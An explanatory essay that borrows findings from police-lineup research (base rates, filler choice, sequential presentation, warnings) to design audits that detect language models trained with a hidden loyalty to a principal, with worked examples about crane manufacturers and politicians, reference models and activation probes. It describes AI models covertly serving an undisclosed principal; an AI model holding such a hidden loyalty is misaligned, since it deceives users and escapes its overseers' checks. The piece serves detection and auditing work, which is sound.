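| Coverage | Named candidate is right | Named candidate is right, if a loyalty is already established | Model is secretly loyal although the audit named no one |
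|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | 92% | 4% |
| 90% | 51% | 89% | 4% |
| 60% | 39% | 77% | 6% |
| 30% | 23% | 54% | 7% |

Even if the list is complete, a named candidate is only slightly more likely than not to be the principal. Evidence that a loyalty exists would raise that probability more than better coverage would.

The auditor usually has to lengthen the list to raise coverage, and a longer list brings more false matches. Suppose that extra names raised coverage from 60% to 80% but doubled every rate of wrong naming. In 1,000 audits, correct names would rise from 36 to 48 and wrong ones from 56 to 106, so a named candidate would be right only 31% of the time, down from 39%. If investigators had already established that the model had a hidden loyalty, that share would fall only from 77% to 75%, and the audit would correctly identify the principal in 48% of cases instead of 36%. On these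 numbers, a short list suits routine screening, and a long one makes more sense once investigators know there is a principal to find.

The auditor cannot determine coverage from the audit's scores. For a rough check, the auditor can have two teams draw up lists independently, then apply the method ecologists use to estimate an animal population from how many animals they catch twice. If one team lists 25 names, the other lists 20, and ten names appear on both, the estimated number of plausible candidates is 25 × 20 / 10, or 50. The two lists together contain only 35 of them. This estimate gives each name equal weight, and it will usually understate how many are missing, because two teams with similar training tend to overlook the same candidates.

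### How often police have the right suspect

Police lineups, which usually have one suspect, can also omit the culprit. The counterpart of coverage here is the base rate, the share of lineups in which the suspect is the culprit. Wixted and Mickes report an estimate of 35% from a 2016 field study of robbery cases in Houston, which implies that 65% of the suspects were innocent. They know of no other quantitative estimate for any real jurisdiction.

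The estimate comes from comparing how often witnesses chose suspects and fillers. In fair six-person lineups, innocent suspects should attract about a fifth as many choices as the five fillers combined. Houston witnesses with low confidence chose fillers 54 times and suspects 15 times, not far above the 11 expected if every suspect were innocent. Those with high confidence chose fillers 17 times and suspects 71 times, compared with the three or four expected on the same assumption. This surplus could come from a few culprits whom witnesses remember well or from many whom they remember poorly. Fitting a statistical model to the pattern of confidence helps distinguish these explanations.

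Wixted and Mickes checked the method on a large laboratory study by fitting the model without information about which suspects were guilty. It estimated base rates of 45% and 60%, when the true figures were 50% and 61%. *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* (Cohen, Starns and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on more than 10,000 identification decisions from 13 experiments. The method worked well for fair lineups but poorly when the suspect stood out. Wixted and Mickes found no sign of such bias in Houston. But Cohen and colleagues found that the method underestimated the base rate when the culprit had shown a weapon, and most of the Houston robberies involved one, so the true base rate there may be higher than 35%.

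The reliability of an identification depends heavily on the base rate. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a witness with a good memory who identifies a guilty suspect 46% of the time and an innocent one 3% of the time. If 35% of suspects are guilty, a suspect this witness identifies is about 89% likely to be guilty. The base rate would have to be at least 55% for that probability to reach 95%.

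A single candidate on an audit list usually starts with a much lower probability. In the invented example, 25 candidates share a 6% probability, or 0.24% each on average. If a test of one candidate were as accurate as that witness, a positive result would raise the candidate's probability to only about 3.6%. The Houston figure suggests that investigators can often have the wrong suspect even when they know a crime has taken place, but it can't be used to estimate coverage in AI audits.

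Wells, Yang and Smalarz (2015), in *Eyewitness identification*, argue that the justice system can control the base rate, the share of lineups that contain the culprit, because police decide whom to put in a lineup. Using data from many published experiments, they found that even modest changes in the base rate can affect the reliability of identifications more than the lineup's instructions or format do. This raises the question of whether police should need reasonable suspicion before putting someone in a lineup.

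Many police officers do not hold themselves to that standard. *Raising the Standard of Evidence for Initiating an Identification Procedure* (McCoy and Katzman, 2021) cites a survey in which 47% of American officers said they would put someone in a lineup on no more than a hunch, and a study of Sacramento lineups in which police had no other evidence against 164 of 348 suspects. Teaching officers about base rates may not be enough to change this. Katzman and Kovera (2021), in *Evidence strength (insufficiently) affects police officers' decisions to place a suspect*, gave 279 officers a hypothetical case after teaching half of them about base rates. The teaching did not make officers more sensitive to the strength of the evidence, and a majority were willing to hold a lineup with no evidence against the suspect.

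McCoy and Katzman favour a written rule that would require police to state the facts behind their suspicion. An auditor could likewise write down a reason for each name, but should be slower to exclude people for lack of evidence. Someone the police leave out of a lineup faces no risk from it, but if an auditor leaves out the true principal, another candidate may be blamed instead. It is safer to keep a weakly supported name on the list with a low starting probability and to require a stronger match before reporting it. A candidate who starts at 35% reaches even odds once the results are about twice as probable if the model is loyal to that candidate as if it is not. For a candidate who starts at 0.24%, the results must be more than 400 times as probable.

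## Choosing control candidates

A candidate's score means little until the auditor knows what an innocent candidate would score on the same test. Lamerton and Roger ran into this problem when they tested language models with and without loyalty training. They told an automated auditor which politician to ask about and which condition was supposed to activate the loyalty, and it held 20 conversations with each model. The smallest model without loyalty training gave loyal-looking answers in 14 conversations (70%), while its trained version, which did have the loyalty, gave them in eight (40%).

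Nobody could have identified the loyal model from these results, though twenty conversations are too few to show that the untrained model really looked more loyal. The automated auditor played angry users who wanted to take extreme action for the politician, and a small model may go along with such a user regardless of who benefits. In another set of tests, which used scripted prompts to draw out an admission, none of the untrained models showed any loyalty after people checked the judge model's verdicts. An auditor therefore can't assume that one test's false-alarm rate applies to another.

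The auditor uses control candidates to measure that rate on the actual test. If the crane model recommends Norrvik in 62% of close contests, the auditor needs to know how often it recommends comparable manufacturers in the same position.

### What fillers add to a test of one suspect

Police sometimes show a witness only the suspect, a procedure called a showup. Any witness who mistakenly says "yes" then identifies the suspect. In a lineup, many of these witnesses pick a filler instead, which researchers call filler siphoning. Fillers also draw some choices away from guilty suspects, but fewer, because the culprit usually matches the witness's memory better than any filler does.

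Researchers on both sides of a long dispute accept that lineups in which everyone is shown at once give better results than showups, but they disagree about whether siphoning is the whole reason. Some think fillers also improve discriminability, which is how well witnesses can tell guilty suspects from innocent ones, however willing they are to choose. Wixted and Mickes propose that witnesses discount the features everyone shares, which would improve discriminability. Smith, Smalarz and Wells argue that fair lineups don't make witnesses any better at telling suspects apart, but do help an outside observer, such as a detective, who knows which lineup members are fillers and can disregard those choices.

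Colloff and Wixted (2019), in *Why are lineups better than showups?*, tried to separate the explanations with a new test. Witnesses saw six faces, with a red border around the suspect. They were told that the other five men were not suspects, and could say only whether the man in the border was the culprit. Witnesses could compare the suspect with the other faces but could not choose them, so if siphoning were the only reason lineups work better, the extra faces should have made no difference.

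In an experiment with 1,003 students, witnesses discriminated better with the extra faces than with a showup. Colloff and Wixted plotted correct identifications against false ones at each level of confidence and measured the area under the curve, which is larger when witnesses discriminate better. The area was 0.06 with the extra faces and 0.04 for a showup. In another experiment, with 1,642 students, they measured a narrower part of the curve. The areas were 0.03 with the extra faces, 0.03 for an ordinary lineup and 0.01 for a showup.

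The benefit was clear only among witnesses who said yes. In the experiment with 1,003 students, the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when Colloff and Wixted included those who said no. An earlier experiment with 1,041 students showed no overall benefit, which they attributed to a badly chosen innocent suspect in one of its two sets of faces.

Simulations also suggest that siphoning is not enough to explain the advantage of lineups. Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of fillers on lineup performance*, used WITNESS to simulate an experiment in which 41% of real witnesses had identified an innocent suspect shown alone (a showup). The best fit produced a rate of 11%. Siphoning gave the simulated lineups an advantage, but a much smaller one than the real lineups had. The fit improved a great deal when the simulated witnesses differed in how readily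 they chose someone, but this variation made showups worse rather than making the fillers absorb more of the mistakes.

The evidence suggests that comparison helps somewhat, at least for witnesses who choose someone, but an auditor doesn't need to settle the dispute. The auditor knows which candidates are controls, and can also make the comparison deliberately by subtracting the controls' scores from the suspect's. Siphoning happens only if the procedure ends with a single winner. When the auditor scores every candidate separately, controls can't draw choices away from the suspect, and they serve to show what an ordinary score looks like.

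### Suspects who stand out

In 1986 a woman picked Leonard Callace out of a lineup as the man who had attacked her. She had described a man with a full beard. Callace had one, but the other five had only moustaches. He spent six years in prison before DNA evidence showed that he was not the attacker.

*Unfair lineups make witnesses more likely to confuse innocent and guilty suspects* (Colloff, Wade and Strange, 2016) uses his case to introduce an experiment with 8,925 people. Each participant watched one of four filmed crimes, in which the culprit had a distinctive mark on his face. In the unfair lineups, only the suspect had such a mark. In the fair lineups, the experimenters either gave everyone the mark or covered that part of every face.

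| Lineup | Identified the culprit | Identified an innocent suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Fair (three versions) | 28–31% | about 9% |
| Unfair | 57% | 36% |

Witnesses who saw a fair lineup chose a guilty suspect about three times as often as an innocent one. When the suspect stood out, the ratio fell to about 1.6. A greater willingness to choose does not fully explain the drop, because witnesses were also worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones when the experimenters compared the lineups at equal rates of false identification. Identifications from unfair lineups were less reliable at every level of confidence. The experimenters estimated the 9% by dividing all the mistaken choices by six.

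An audit can be unfair if the controls are much less well known than the candidate being tested. Suppose the candidate is Norrvik, one of the largest crane manufacturers in Europe, and the controls are five small workshops. A model with no hidden loyalty may recommend Norrvik far more often than the workshops because its training data contains more about Norrvik's cranes.

### Matching fillers to the description or to the suspect

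Police can keep a suspect from standing out in a lineup by choosing fillers who fit the witness's description of the culprit or who look like the suspect. In a national survey of American police agencies, 31% said they chose fillers who looked as much like the suspect as possible.

*Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups* (Colloff, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple model to work out the downside of this. In the model, a face has 20 features, each with five possible settings, and the witness remembers all 20 of the culprit's features. The witness's description mentions five of them, so everyone in the lineup matches the culprit on those five. A guilty suspect also matches on the other 15. An innocent person has a one in five chance of matching on each of the 15, so on average they match on three of those and on eight features in total.

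Each feature adds some random noise to the witness's sense of recognition, and over 20 features the noise has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. The gap between a guilty suspect and the average filler, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

*d′* = (20 − 8) / √20 = 2.68

If the suspect is guilty, fillers the police choose to resemble him also resemble the culprit. Fillers who match him on 13 features would reduce the gap to 1.57, while fillers who match him only on the description would widen it to 3.35, making him easier for the witness to identify.

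If the suspect is innocent, fillers who look like him resemble the culprit, whose face the police have never seen, no more on average than fillers who look unlike him. Each undescribed feature has five possible settings, so an innocent suspect differs from the culprit on it 80% of the time. In those cases, a filler who differs from the suspect has a one in four chance of matching the culprit. His overall chance of a match is therefore 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, the same as anyone else's.

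The model therefore predicts that the police should choose fillers who fit the description but otherwise look unlike the suspect. Colloff and colleagues tested this on 10,559 people, who watched a video of a man stealing a laptop. They collected 328 photographs that fitted his description and used one of middling similarity as the innocent suspect. They sorted the other 327 into three equal groups by how closely people thought they resembled the suspect in the lineup. Compared with the most similar fillers, the least similar ones raised correct identifications by about 10% and left false identifications about the same.

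A second experiment, with 9,173 people, made only one change: the researchers sorted fillers by their likeness to the culprit even when the suspect was innocent, which real police could not do. Dissimilar fillers again increased correct identifications, but this time they also increased false ones, and witnesses were better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones when the fillers were similar.

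According to the model, false identifications rose because the innocent suspect stood out. He still matched the culprit on about eight features, but fillers chosen for looking unlike the culprit matched on fewer. To explain why discrimination got worse, Colloff and colleagues add the assumption that witnesses discount features shared by everyone in the lineup. Witnesses therefore give less weight to the features that make an innocent suspect look like the culprit when the fillers share them, but may mistakenly identify him from those features when the fillers lack them.

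In experiments of this kind, the lineups with a guilty suspect usually contain different people from the lineups with an innocent one. Oriet and Fitzgerald (2017), in *The single lineup paradigm*, avoided this weakness by showing participants the same lineup and changing the video. Some had watched the man who appeared in the lineup, and others had watched a similar-looking man who did not. For comparison, another group saw the more usual arrangement, an innocent suspect among fillers matched to the culprit. The results below come from their third experiment, which had 356 participants and used three pairs of men.

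| Similarity of fillers | Identified the culprit | Identified an innocent suspect, fillers matched to him | Identified an innocent suspect, fillers matched to the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 78% | 26% | 35% |
| High | 57% | 21% | 8% |

Similar fillers protected innocent suspects well only when the experimenters had matched them to the culprit. The fall from 26% to 21% was not statistically significant, but the groups of 62 to 65 people could have been too small to detect a modest benefit. In Oriet and Fitzgerald's first experiment, the most similar fillers cut correct identifications from 58% to 24% and left the innocent suspect's risk of being identified at 6 or 7%. They also reduced how often witnesses rejected a lineup without the culprit, from 76% to 55%.

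*Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity*, a registered report with predictions set before data collection, predicted better discrimination with dissimilar fillers, but discrimination was slightly better with similar ones. Its fillers matched the suspect's general demographics rather than a description of the culprit, and witnesses chose the innocent suspect from the dissimilar lineups more often than chance would predict. This fits the view that fillers can safely differ from the suspect only if they first match the description. It also shows that matching on demographics alone, though a plausible shortcut, can easily produce an unfair lineup.

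Which fillers are suitable also depends on how the suspect came to the police's attention. Oriet and Fitzgerald imagine an innocent man whom the police suspect because of earlier burglaries. He has no special reason to look like the culprit, so fillers who fit the description will do. But if the police suspect him because someone thought he looked like the man in a security video, he probably does look like the culprit and needs fillers who match him more closely. Colloff and colleagues' model also predicts that dissimilar fillers raise the risk for an innocent lookalike.

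If an auditor put Brackwell on the list because the model praised it in earlier transcripts, controls of the same size and nationality may not be enough, even if the auditor tests the model on new conversations. Some of the controls should be manufacturers that the model also praises. If Brackwell is on the list only because it had access to the training data, matching on size and nationality should be enough.

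### Counting the plausible alternatives

A lineup of six may contain only three people whom anyone would seriously consider. Researchers check this by asking mock witnesses, who did not see the crime, to read the culprit's description and pick the lineup member who fits it best. Yang and colleagues similarly call a lineup fair if people who have never seen any of its members are as likely to pick the suspect as any given filler. By this definition, a lineup can be fair even if its members look quite different from one another.

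The mock witnesses' choices also give the lineup's effective size, the number of members who are realistic alternatives. A common measure is

effective size = 1 / (*p₁*² + *p₂*² + … + *pₙ*²)

where each *p* is the share of mock witnesses who pick that member. If 40 mock witnesses spread their choices evenly over six people, the effective size is 6. Suppose instead that they choose like this.

| Lineup member | Mock witnesses | Share | Share squared |
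|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 20 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| Filler 1 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Filler 2 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Filler 3 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Filler 4 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Filler 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 0.325, so the effective size is about 3.1. People who know nothing about the crime choose the suspect half the time, three times an even share. The effective size would be the same if a filler had attracted those 20 choices, so researchers also report the suspect's share.

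A lineup that passes a mock-witness test can still be unfair to a particular innocent suspect, as happened in Colloff and Wixted's first experiment. One of their lineups had an effective size of about 3.8, and only 22.5% of mock witnesses picked the innocent suspect, not far above an even share. In another study, people watched the video of the crime before seeing the same faces, and 45% of those who chose anyone chose him. He looked like the culprit in ways that were not in the description.

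Colloff and Wixted replaced him with a man who did worse on the test, with 32.5% of mock witnesses picking him. Of the people who had seen the video and picked someone, only 16% picked the replacement. The test had erred in both directions because it measures how well people fit a description, and real witnesses remember more than they describe.

An auditor can run something like a mock-witness test on a reference model, a similar model without the suspected loyalty. If the reference model recommends Norrvik in half of its answers and divides the rest among five controls as in the table, the controls are too weak, and the auditor can replace them before testing the suspected model. This use of a reference model is an inference from the lineup procedure and would have the same blind spot. Controls that appear fair when tested on a model with no loyalty might still let Brackwell stand out in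 a model loyal to Norrvik, because Brackwell is the only one that resembles Norrvik.

### How far a loyalty spreads to other names

How much resemblance matters depends on how far the loyalty has spread. Lamerton and Roger's three main models each showed the loyalty in about 70% of conversations about the right politician under the right condition, and hardly ever in conversations about the eight other politicians. For models like these, almost any comparable politician would make a good control, although even seeing no cases in 100 conversations would not rule out a true rate of almost 4%.

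The variant trained without examples of refusing to act for the wrong politician is a harder case, because its loyalty spread to politicians who resembled its principal. The spread was very uneven. Of the eight politicians, only the closest scored above 25%.

An auditor who used all eight as controls would have compared the true principal's 77% with their combined 19%. An auditor who used only the closest politician would have compared it with 53%, a figure based on just 17 conversations, so that politician's true rate could have been anywhere from about 31% to 74%. That auditor would have found it much harder to attribute the loyalty to the right person.

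Because the model's loyalty spreads to candidates who resemble its principal, a close neighbour makes a poor baseline. Its score includes some of the loyalty that the auditor is trying to measure. But an auditor who leaves out all close neighbours cannot tell whether a high score reflects loyalty to one politician or to a whole political camp.

### A set of controls for an audit

Nobody has compared different sets of controls in audits for secret loyalties, so most of this design is inference. Lamerton and Roger's results directly support testing an untrained model and watching for spread to similar names. The advice on matching comes from research on faces, and the advice to use fictional controls comes from general reasoning.

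| Control | Example when Norrvik is the suspect | What it helps to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched control | A manufacturer of similar size, price and reputation | The score an ordinary candidate would get | It may not be innocent |
| Fictional control | An invented manufacturer with a complete bid | The effect of the wording and the judge model | The model knows nothing about it |
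| Near neighbour | A manufacturer that sells to the same ports | Whether a loyalty has spread | It may share the loyalty |
| Reference model | The same tests on an earlier version of the model | Preferences that predate the suspected training | It may already have the loyalty |

Matched controls should share any trait that could give the candidate a high score even if the model has no loyalty to it, just as the fillers in a police lineup should match the witness's description. For politicians, these traits include fame, ideology and how often the model mentions them. The auditor can estimate how often a politician is mentioned by asking a reference model the same kinds of questions without naming anyone, then counting the names in its answers. For crane manufacturers, size, price range and region may matter more than ideology.

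A control can be matched too closely. A manufacturer owned by Norrvik's parent company would seem an excellent match, but a model that serves the parent company might favour both, leaving no gap between them. The auditor should therefore match on general characteristics and avoid controls that would gain from the same loyalty. Similarly, the fillers in a police lineup should fit the description but otherwise look unlike the suspect.

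An auditor can usually only presume that a real company used as a control is innocent, whereas the police know that their lineup fillers are. If a matched control gets the highest score, the most likely explanation is that the test is error-prone, but the control could also be the true principal. It helps to look at each control's score as well as the average, because one favoured control can raise the average enough to hide a loyalty to the suspect.

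Fictional controls avoid this uncertainty, because no one can have trained the model to serve a company the auditor has just invented. If the model strongly favours an invented manufacturer over an equivalent rival, something is wrong with the tenders or the judge. But invented manufacturers have no reputation, so a model might prefer all the established firms to all the fictional ones. An auditor who used only fictional controls would then find every real candidate suspicious. Including the same amount of information about each firm in the tender reduces this difference but doesn't remove it.

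Adding controls also makes an innocent suspect less likely to get the highest score by luck. If the suspect is interchangeable with the controls, this happens one time in six with five controls and one time in 20 with 19. The risk is higher if the controls are poorly matched, and adding more small workshops would hardly help Norrvik. In Wetmore and colleagues' simulations, lineups of three, six and 12 people distinguished guilty from innocent suspects about equally well when the suspect did not stand out. An auditor who scores each candidate separately gains more from extra controls than a witness does, because the extra scores also give a better estimate of how much innocent scores vary.

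A reference model lets the auditor subtract a preexisting preference. This invented example has five matched controls, and each manufacturer competes in 200 tenders against a rival with an equivalent bid.

| Model | Recommends Norrvik | Recommends the controls, on average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under audit | 62% | 50% | 12 points |
| Reference model | 58% | 49% | 9 points |

The first row looks like evidence of a loyalty only when read without the reference model's results. The reference model already favored Norrvik by nine points, which leaves an excess of three. The standard error of that excess is more than five points, so the excess could easily be due to chance. If the reference model had recommended Norrvik in only 50% of tenders, the excess would have been 11 points, or about two standard errors.

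The subtraction works only if the reference model does not have the loyalty. An earlier version from the same developer is the closest match, but if someone installed the loyalty before that version was saved, both models have it and the subtraction removes it. Another developer's model is less likely to have the same loyalty but will differ in many other ways. An auditor should use one of each if possible, and should be suspicious if the two results differ.

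The hackathon project *LoyalLens*, by the GitHub user 2vane, compared a loyal model with a reference model trained on the same material except for about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) in the answers. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, separated the two perfectly, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. Because the models were so closely matched, the loyalty was the only plausible explanation for the difference. An ordinary reference model differs from the audited model in many more ways, and a probe might pick up any of them.

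The probe did not transfer from one principal to another, so 2vane claims to detect loyalty to a given principal, not loyalty in general. The principals were fictional and the models small, so real loyalties may behave differently. If the result holds, though, a probe built for Brackwell could miss a loyalty to Norrvik. An auditor who relies on activations will then need a separate probe for each suspect, and a matched pair of models to build each one.

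## Presenting the candidates and wording the question

After choosing the candidates and controls, the auditor has to decide whether a judge should consider them together or one at a time, and what to ask about them. Psychologists have argued about the same decisions in police lineups since the 1980s.

### Showing faces one at a time

In a sequential lineup, the witness sees one face at a time, instead of everyone at once as in a simultaneous lineup, and must say yes or no to each face before seeing the next. Many sequential lineups have a stopping rule that ends the procedure at the first yes, so the witness never sees the remaining faces. A witness who says no to every face has rejected the lineup.

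Rod Lindsay and Gary Wells published the first comparison of the two formats in 1985. They expected witnesses who couldn't compare faces to make fewer relative judgments and therefore pick fewer innocent people. *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup* gives their results.

| Presentation | Chose the guilty suspect | Chose the innocent suspect | Ratio of correct to false choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 58% | 43% | 1.3 |
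| One at a time | 50% | 17% | 2.9 |

Suppose police held 100 lineups with a guilty suspect and 100 with an innocent one. On these figures, switching to the sequential format would prevent the identification of 26 innocent suspects and eight guilty ones. The chance that an identified suspect was guilty would rise from 57% to 75%. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* (Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) reports that Canada, the United Kingdom and about 30% of American jurisdictions adopted some form of sequential lineup because of results like these.

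### Accuracy or caution?

The ratio of correct to false choices can rise simply because witnesses become more cautious. In a worked example from *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup*, the witnesses' ability to tell guilty suspects from innocent ones is the same in every row. Experimenters separate caution from accuracy with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, as Colloff and Wixted did in their showup experiments. To plot the curve, they first count only the most confident choices, then add the less confident ones.

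| Choices counted | Correct | False | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence only | 37% | 2% | 18.5 |
| High or medium confidence | 50% | 6% | 8.3 |
| Any confidence | 63% | 15% | 4.2 |

Plotting the rate of correct choices against the rate of false ones gives three points on a single curve. More cautious witnesses move down the curve, making fewer correct and false choices. A procedure that improves discriminability raises the whole curve, so witnesses make more correct choices at any given rate of false ones.

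The 1985 results suggest a real gain in accuracy, beyond what caution alone would explain. The rate of false choices fell from 43% to 17%. If greater caution were the only cause, a simple model in which the evidence for guilty and innocent suspects follows two bell curves of equal width predicts that witnesses would have picked the culprit about 28% of the time. The actual witnesses picked him 50% of the time.

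Most later studies found a smaller gain or none. *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup* cites a count in which about 87% of studies comparing the two formats had less extreme results than the first study. A 2011 meta-analysis by Nancy Steblay, Jennifer Dysart and Wells still favoured sequential lineups, which reduced false choices by 22 percentage points and correct ones by only eight. But the critics point out that the 22 points included choices of fillers, and choosing a filler harms nobody. When they counted only choices of an innocent suspect, the reduction was about four points.

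Kaesler and colleagues ran an experiment in which 589 people each watched a short video of a woman and then looked for her in a six-person lineup. They drew all the faces from one pool of 16 women, so the result did not depend on how well they chose a single suspect. The sequential version of the lineup had a stopping rule.

| Outcome | All together | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the target when she was present | 71% | 58% |
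| Chose anyone when she was absent | 57% | 43% |
| Estimated risk to one innocent suspect | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Ratio of correct to false choices | 7.5 | 8.1 |

The sequential format reduced both kinds of choice but hardly changed their ratio. Kaesler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each format and estimated almost the same discriminability for both (1.83 together, 1.89 one at a time), but a stricter threshold for choosing in the sequential lineup.

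They then combined this experiment with earlier ones, totaling 36 datasets and 10,913 people. Simultaneous lineups had an average advantage in discriminability of 0.09, which is close to zero. The extra caution appeared in the older studies and in the new experiment, but not in the average of eight studies published since 2011. The evidence doesn't support a large advantage in accuracy for either format.

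Supporters of sequential lineups reply that a four-point drop in false choices may be a large proportional reduction, since few witnesses choose any particular innocent suspect from a fair lineup. They also argue that some of the extra correct identifications from simultaneous lineups are lucky guesses, which a court should not count as evidence.

The first reply is a reasonable argument for caution, but police could get much the same benefit from a simultaneous lineup by disregarding low-confidence identifications. The second reply assumes that a witness either recognises the culprit or knows nothing, and McAdoo and Gronlund's ranking experiments are evidence against that assumption.

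### What it costs to stop at the first match

Kaesler and colleagues estimated the strength of the witness's memory. A stopping rule can still make decisions worse by ending the test early, and their models can be used to calculate how much worse.

If the right candidate is missing, both formats name someone whenever at least one innocent candidate passes the threshold. At the same threshold, they are therefore equally likely to make a false accusation. The difference arises when the right candidate is present. A rule that considers everyone can choose the highest score, whereas a stopping rule chooses whoever passes first. If there are *n* candidates in random order, the stopping rule names the right one with probability

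*h* × [1 + (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + … + (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹] / *n*

where *h* is the chance that the right candidate passes and *p* is the chance that a wrong one does.

Suppose an auditor has 25 candidates, one of whom is the true principal. The principal passes the threshold 80% of the time, and each of the others passes 5% of the time. If the scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the results are as follows.

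| Rule | Names the true principal | Names someone else | Names no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first candidate to pass | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Score all 25, then take the highest that passes | 67% | 27% | 6% |

An auditor who stops early saves some money but identifies the wrong principal almost half the time. Accuracy also depends heavily on the order of testing. With this stopping rule, the auditor identifies the true principal 80% of the time if it comes first on the list and only 23% if it comes last.

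For human witnesses, removing the stopping rule causes other problems. In an experiment by Menne and colleagues, people looking at a sequential lineup could say yes more than once, and only their last yes counted. When the culprit was absent from a six-person lineup, they rejected it 36% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw everyone together. They also chose the innocent suspect more often (16% against 11%) and the culprit no more often. Much of the caution in other sequential lineups may therefore come from knowing that the first yes is final. (Menne and colleagues say that the original 1985 procedure also continued after a yes, while Kaesler and colleagues say that it stopped.)

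British police show the witness nine people on video, one after another, and repeat the whole set before asking for a decision. This procedure has produced worse ROC results than a simultaneous lineup. Kaesler and colleagues suggest that witnesses struggle to keep so many faces in mind and that the new faces interfere with their memory of the culprit. An auditor can avoid these problems by starting a new conversation for each test, so that information about one candidate doesn't affect how the model treats the next.

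### Position and the number of options

Mayer, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Lineup position affects guessing-based selection but not culprit-presence detection*, placed suspects at random in six-person lineups and tested about 2,580 people in each of two formats, simultaneous and sequential. The first position received 20% of the choices in simultaneous lineups and 23% in sequential ones, compared with about 17% if position made no difference.

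The extra choices appeared to be guesses, since witnesses detected the culprit equally well in every position. Always putting the suspect first would therefore make identifications less reliable. Many police officers avoid the first position, but a witness who learned of this habit could rule out whoever appears there. Placing the suspect at random removes this clue and spreads the extra risk evenly.

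Mayer and colleagues left out sequential lineups in which the witness said yes more than once, about 40% of the total, because any rule for deciding which yes counts can create its own position effect. Counting the first yes favours faces shown early, and counting the last favours faces shown late.

Language models can also favour an option because of its position or label. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, asked models to decide which of two hidden instructions had produced a piece of text. An earlier version of the work used the choice between instructions to love owls and to love eagles as its main example of a task these models did badly. When Amram corrected the test to present the options in both orders, the models did about as well on that comparison as the method that was supposed to outperform them.

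An auditor can make the same correction. Suppose a judge model has to pick which of two bids the crane model favoured. It picks Norrvik in 68% of cases when Norrvik is listed first and 48% when Norrvik is listed second. Averaging the two orders gives 58%, so being listed first adds ten points. An auditor who always listed Norrvik, the suspect, first would have reported 68%.

The number of options matters too. Menne and colleagues varied lineup size in two experiments with about 1,500 people each. These are the results for people who saw all the lineup members at once.

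| People in the lineup | Chose the culprit | Chose the innocent suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 26% |
| 5 | 41% | 15% |
| 3 | 49% | 18% |
| 6 | 37% | 11% |

Larger lineups protected innocent suspects, but witnesses guessed more often and were worse at detecting the culprit even after the analysis accounted for the number of faces. The researchers suggest that each extra face takes some attention away from the others.

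A judge model that reads about 25 companies in one prompt might have a similar difficulty, although nobody has tested this in audits for secret loyalties. If the judge sees one candidate at a time, a longer list can't make any single judgment harder.

### Making it easier to choose no one

Police can warn a witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup. In 1981, Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine tested such a warning with 100 students who had seen a man damage equipment during a demonstration. One group received instructions implying that the culprit was present, and their answer form had no obvious way to reject the lineup. The other group were told that he might be absent, and they could circle a zero to reject the lineup.

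Menne, Winter and colleagues (2022) reconstructed the numbers in *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model*. When the culprit was absent, 17 of the 22 students who had not received the warning (77%) chose someone, compared with nine of the 27 who had (33%). When the culprit was present, the warned students identified him slightly more often (83% compared with 75%). The experiment changed the warning and the answer form together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

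James Lampinen and colleagues later tested three sets of instructions on 995 students. The detailed warning also said that clearing an innocent person was as important as finding the culprit, and that the investigation would continue whatever the witness decided. The percentages below come from the same reconstruction, which assumes equal group sizes.

| Instructions | Identified the culprit | Wrongly rejected the lineup | Correctly rejected the lineup |
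|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 41% | 6% | 9% |
| Standard warning | 36% | 13% | 30% |
| Detailed warning | 34% | 20% | 28% |

The standard warning more than tripled correct rejections, and the extra sentences in the detailed one did not raise them further. But about 70% of the students who received a warning still chose an innocent person when the culprit was missing. In their reanalysis, Menne and colleagues found that warnings reduced guessing without reliably changing witnesses' ability to detect the culprit. *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup* also concludes that warnings make witnesses more cautious but not more accurate. Warnings are still worth using, and they are easy to add.

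Another approach is to add a "no one" option alongside the faces. Researchers gave children a "wildcard", a silhouette with a question mark, so that a child who did not see the culprit in the lineup could still point at something. In most studies, the wildcard reduced false choices when the culprit was absent and did not lead children to reject more lineups that contained him. This is better than a warning achieves, because greater caution alone would have made children reject more lineups of both kinds. However, some smaller studies of similar cards found no reliable effect, and adults may have less need for something to point at.

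A practice lineup that leaves out the person the witness is looking for can also teach the witness, before the real test, that rejecting everyone is an acceptable answer. Menne and colleagues report that techniques developed to help children and older adults reject lineups improved their ability to detect that the culprit was absent. An auditor could give a judge model a few worked examples in which the correct answer is that no candidate fits, but whether this helps would need to be tested.

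Some researchers have tried an elimination lineup, which asks the witness two questions. The witness first picks the face most like the culprit's, and the officer removes the others. The witness then says whether the remaining person is the culprit. The first answer is not an identification, because the witness had to choose someone. The software that identifies the model behind a coding agent also separates these two questions.

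### Keeping the suspect's identity from whoever runs the test

An officer who knows which person in a lineup is the suspect may unintentionally give the witness a hint. In blind administration, the officer running the lineup does not know who the suspect is. Blinding is standard in medical trials, but *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup* found surprisingly little evidence about its effect on lineups.

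One study of culprit-absent lineups found that blind administration, in which the officer running the lineup does not know who the suspect is, reduced false identifications in sequential lineups but not in simultaneous ones. Another found that the ratio of guilty to innocent suspects identified was higher when the administrator was blind. A third showed that a blind administrator can still influence a witness, for example by encouraging the witness to choose somebody.

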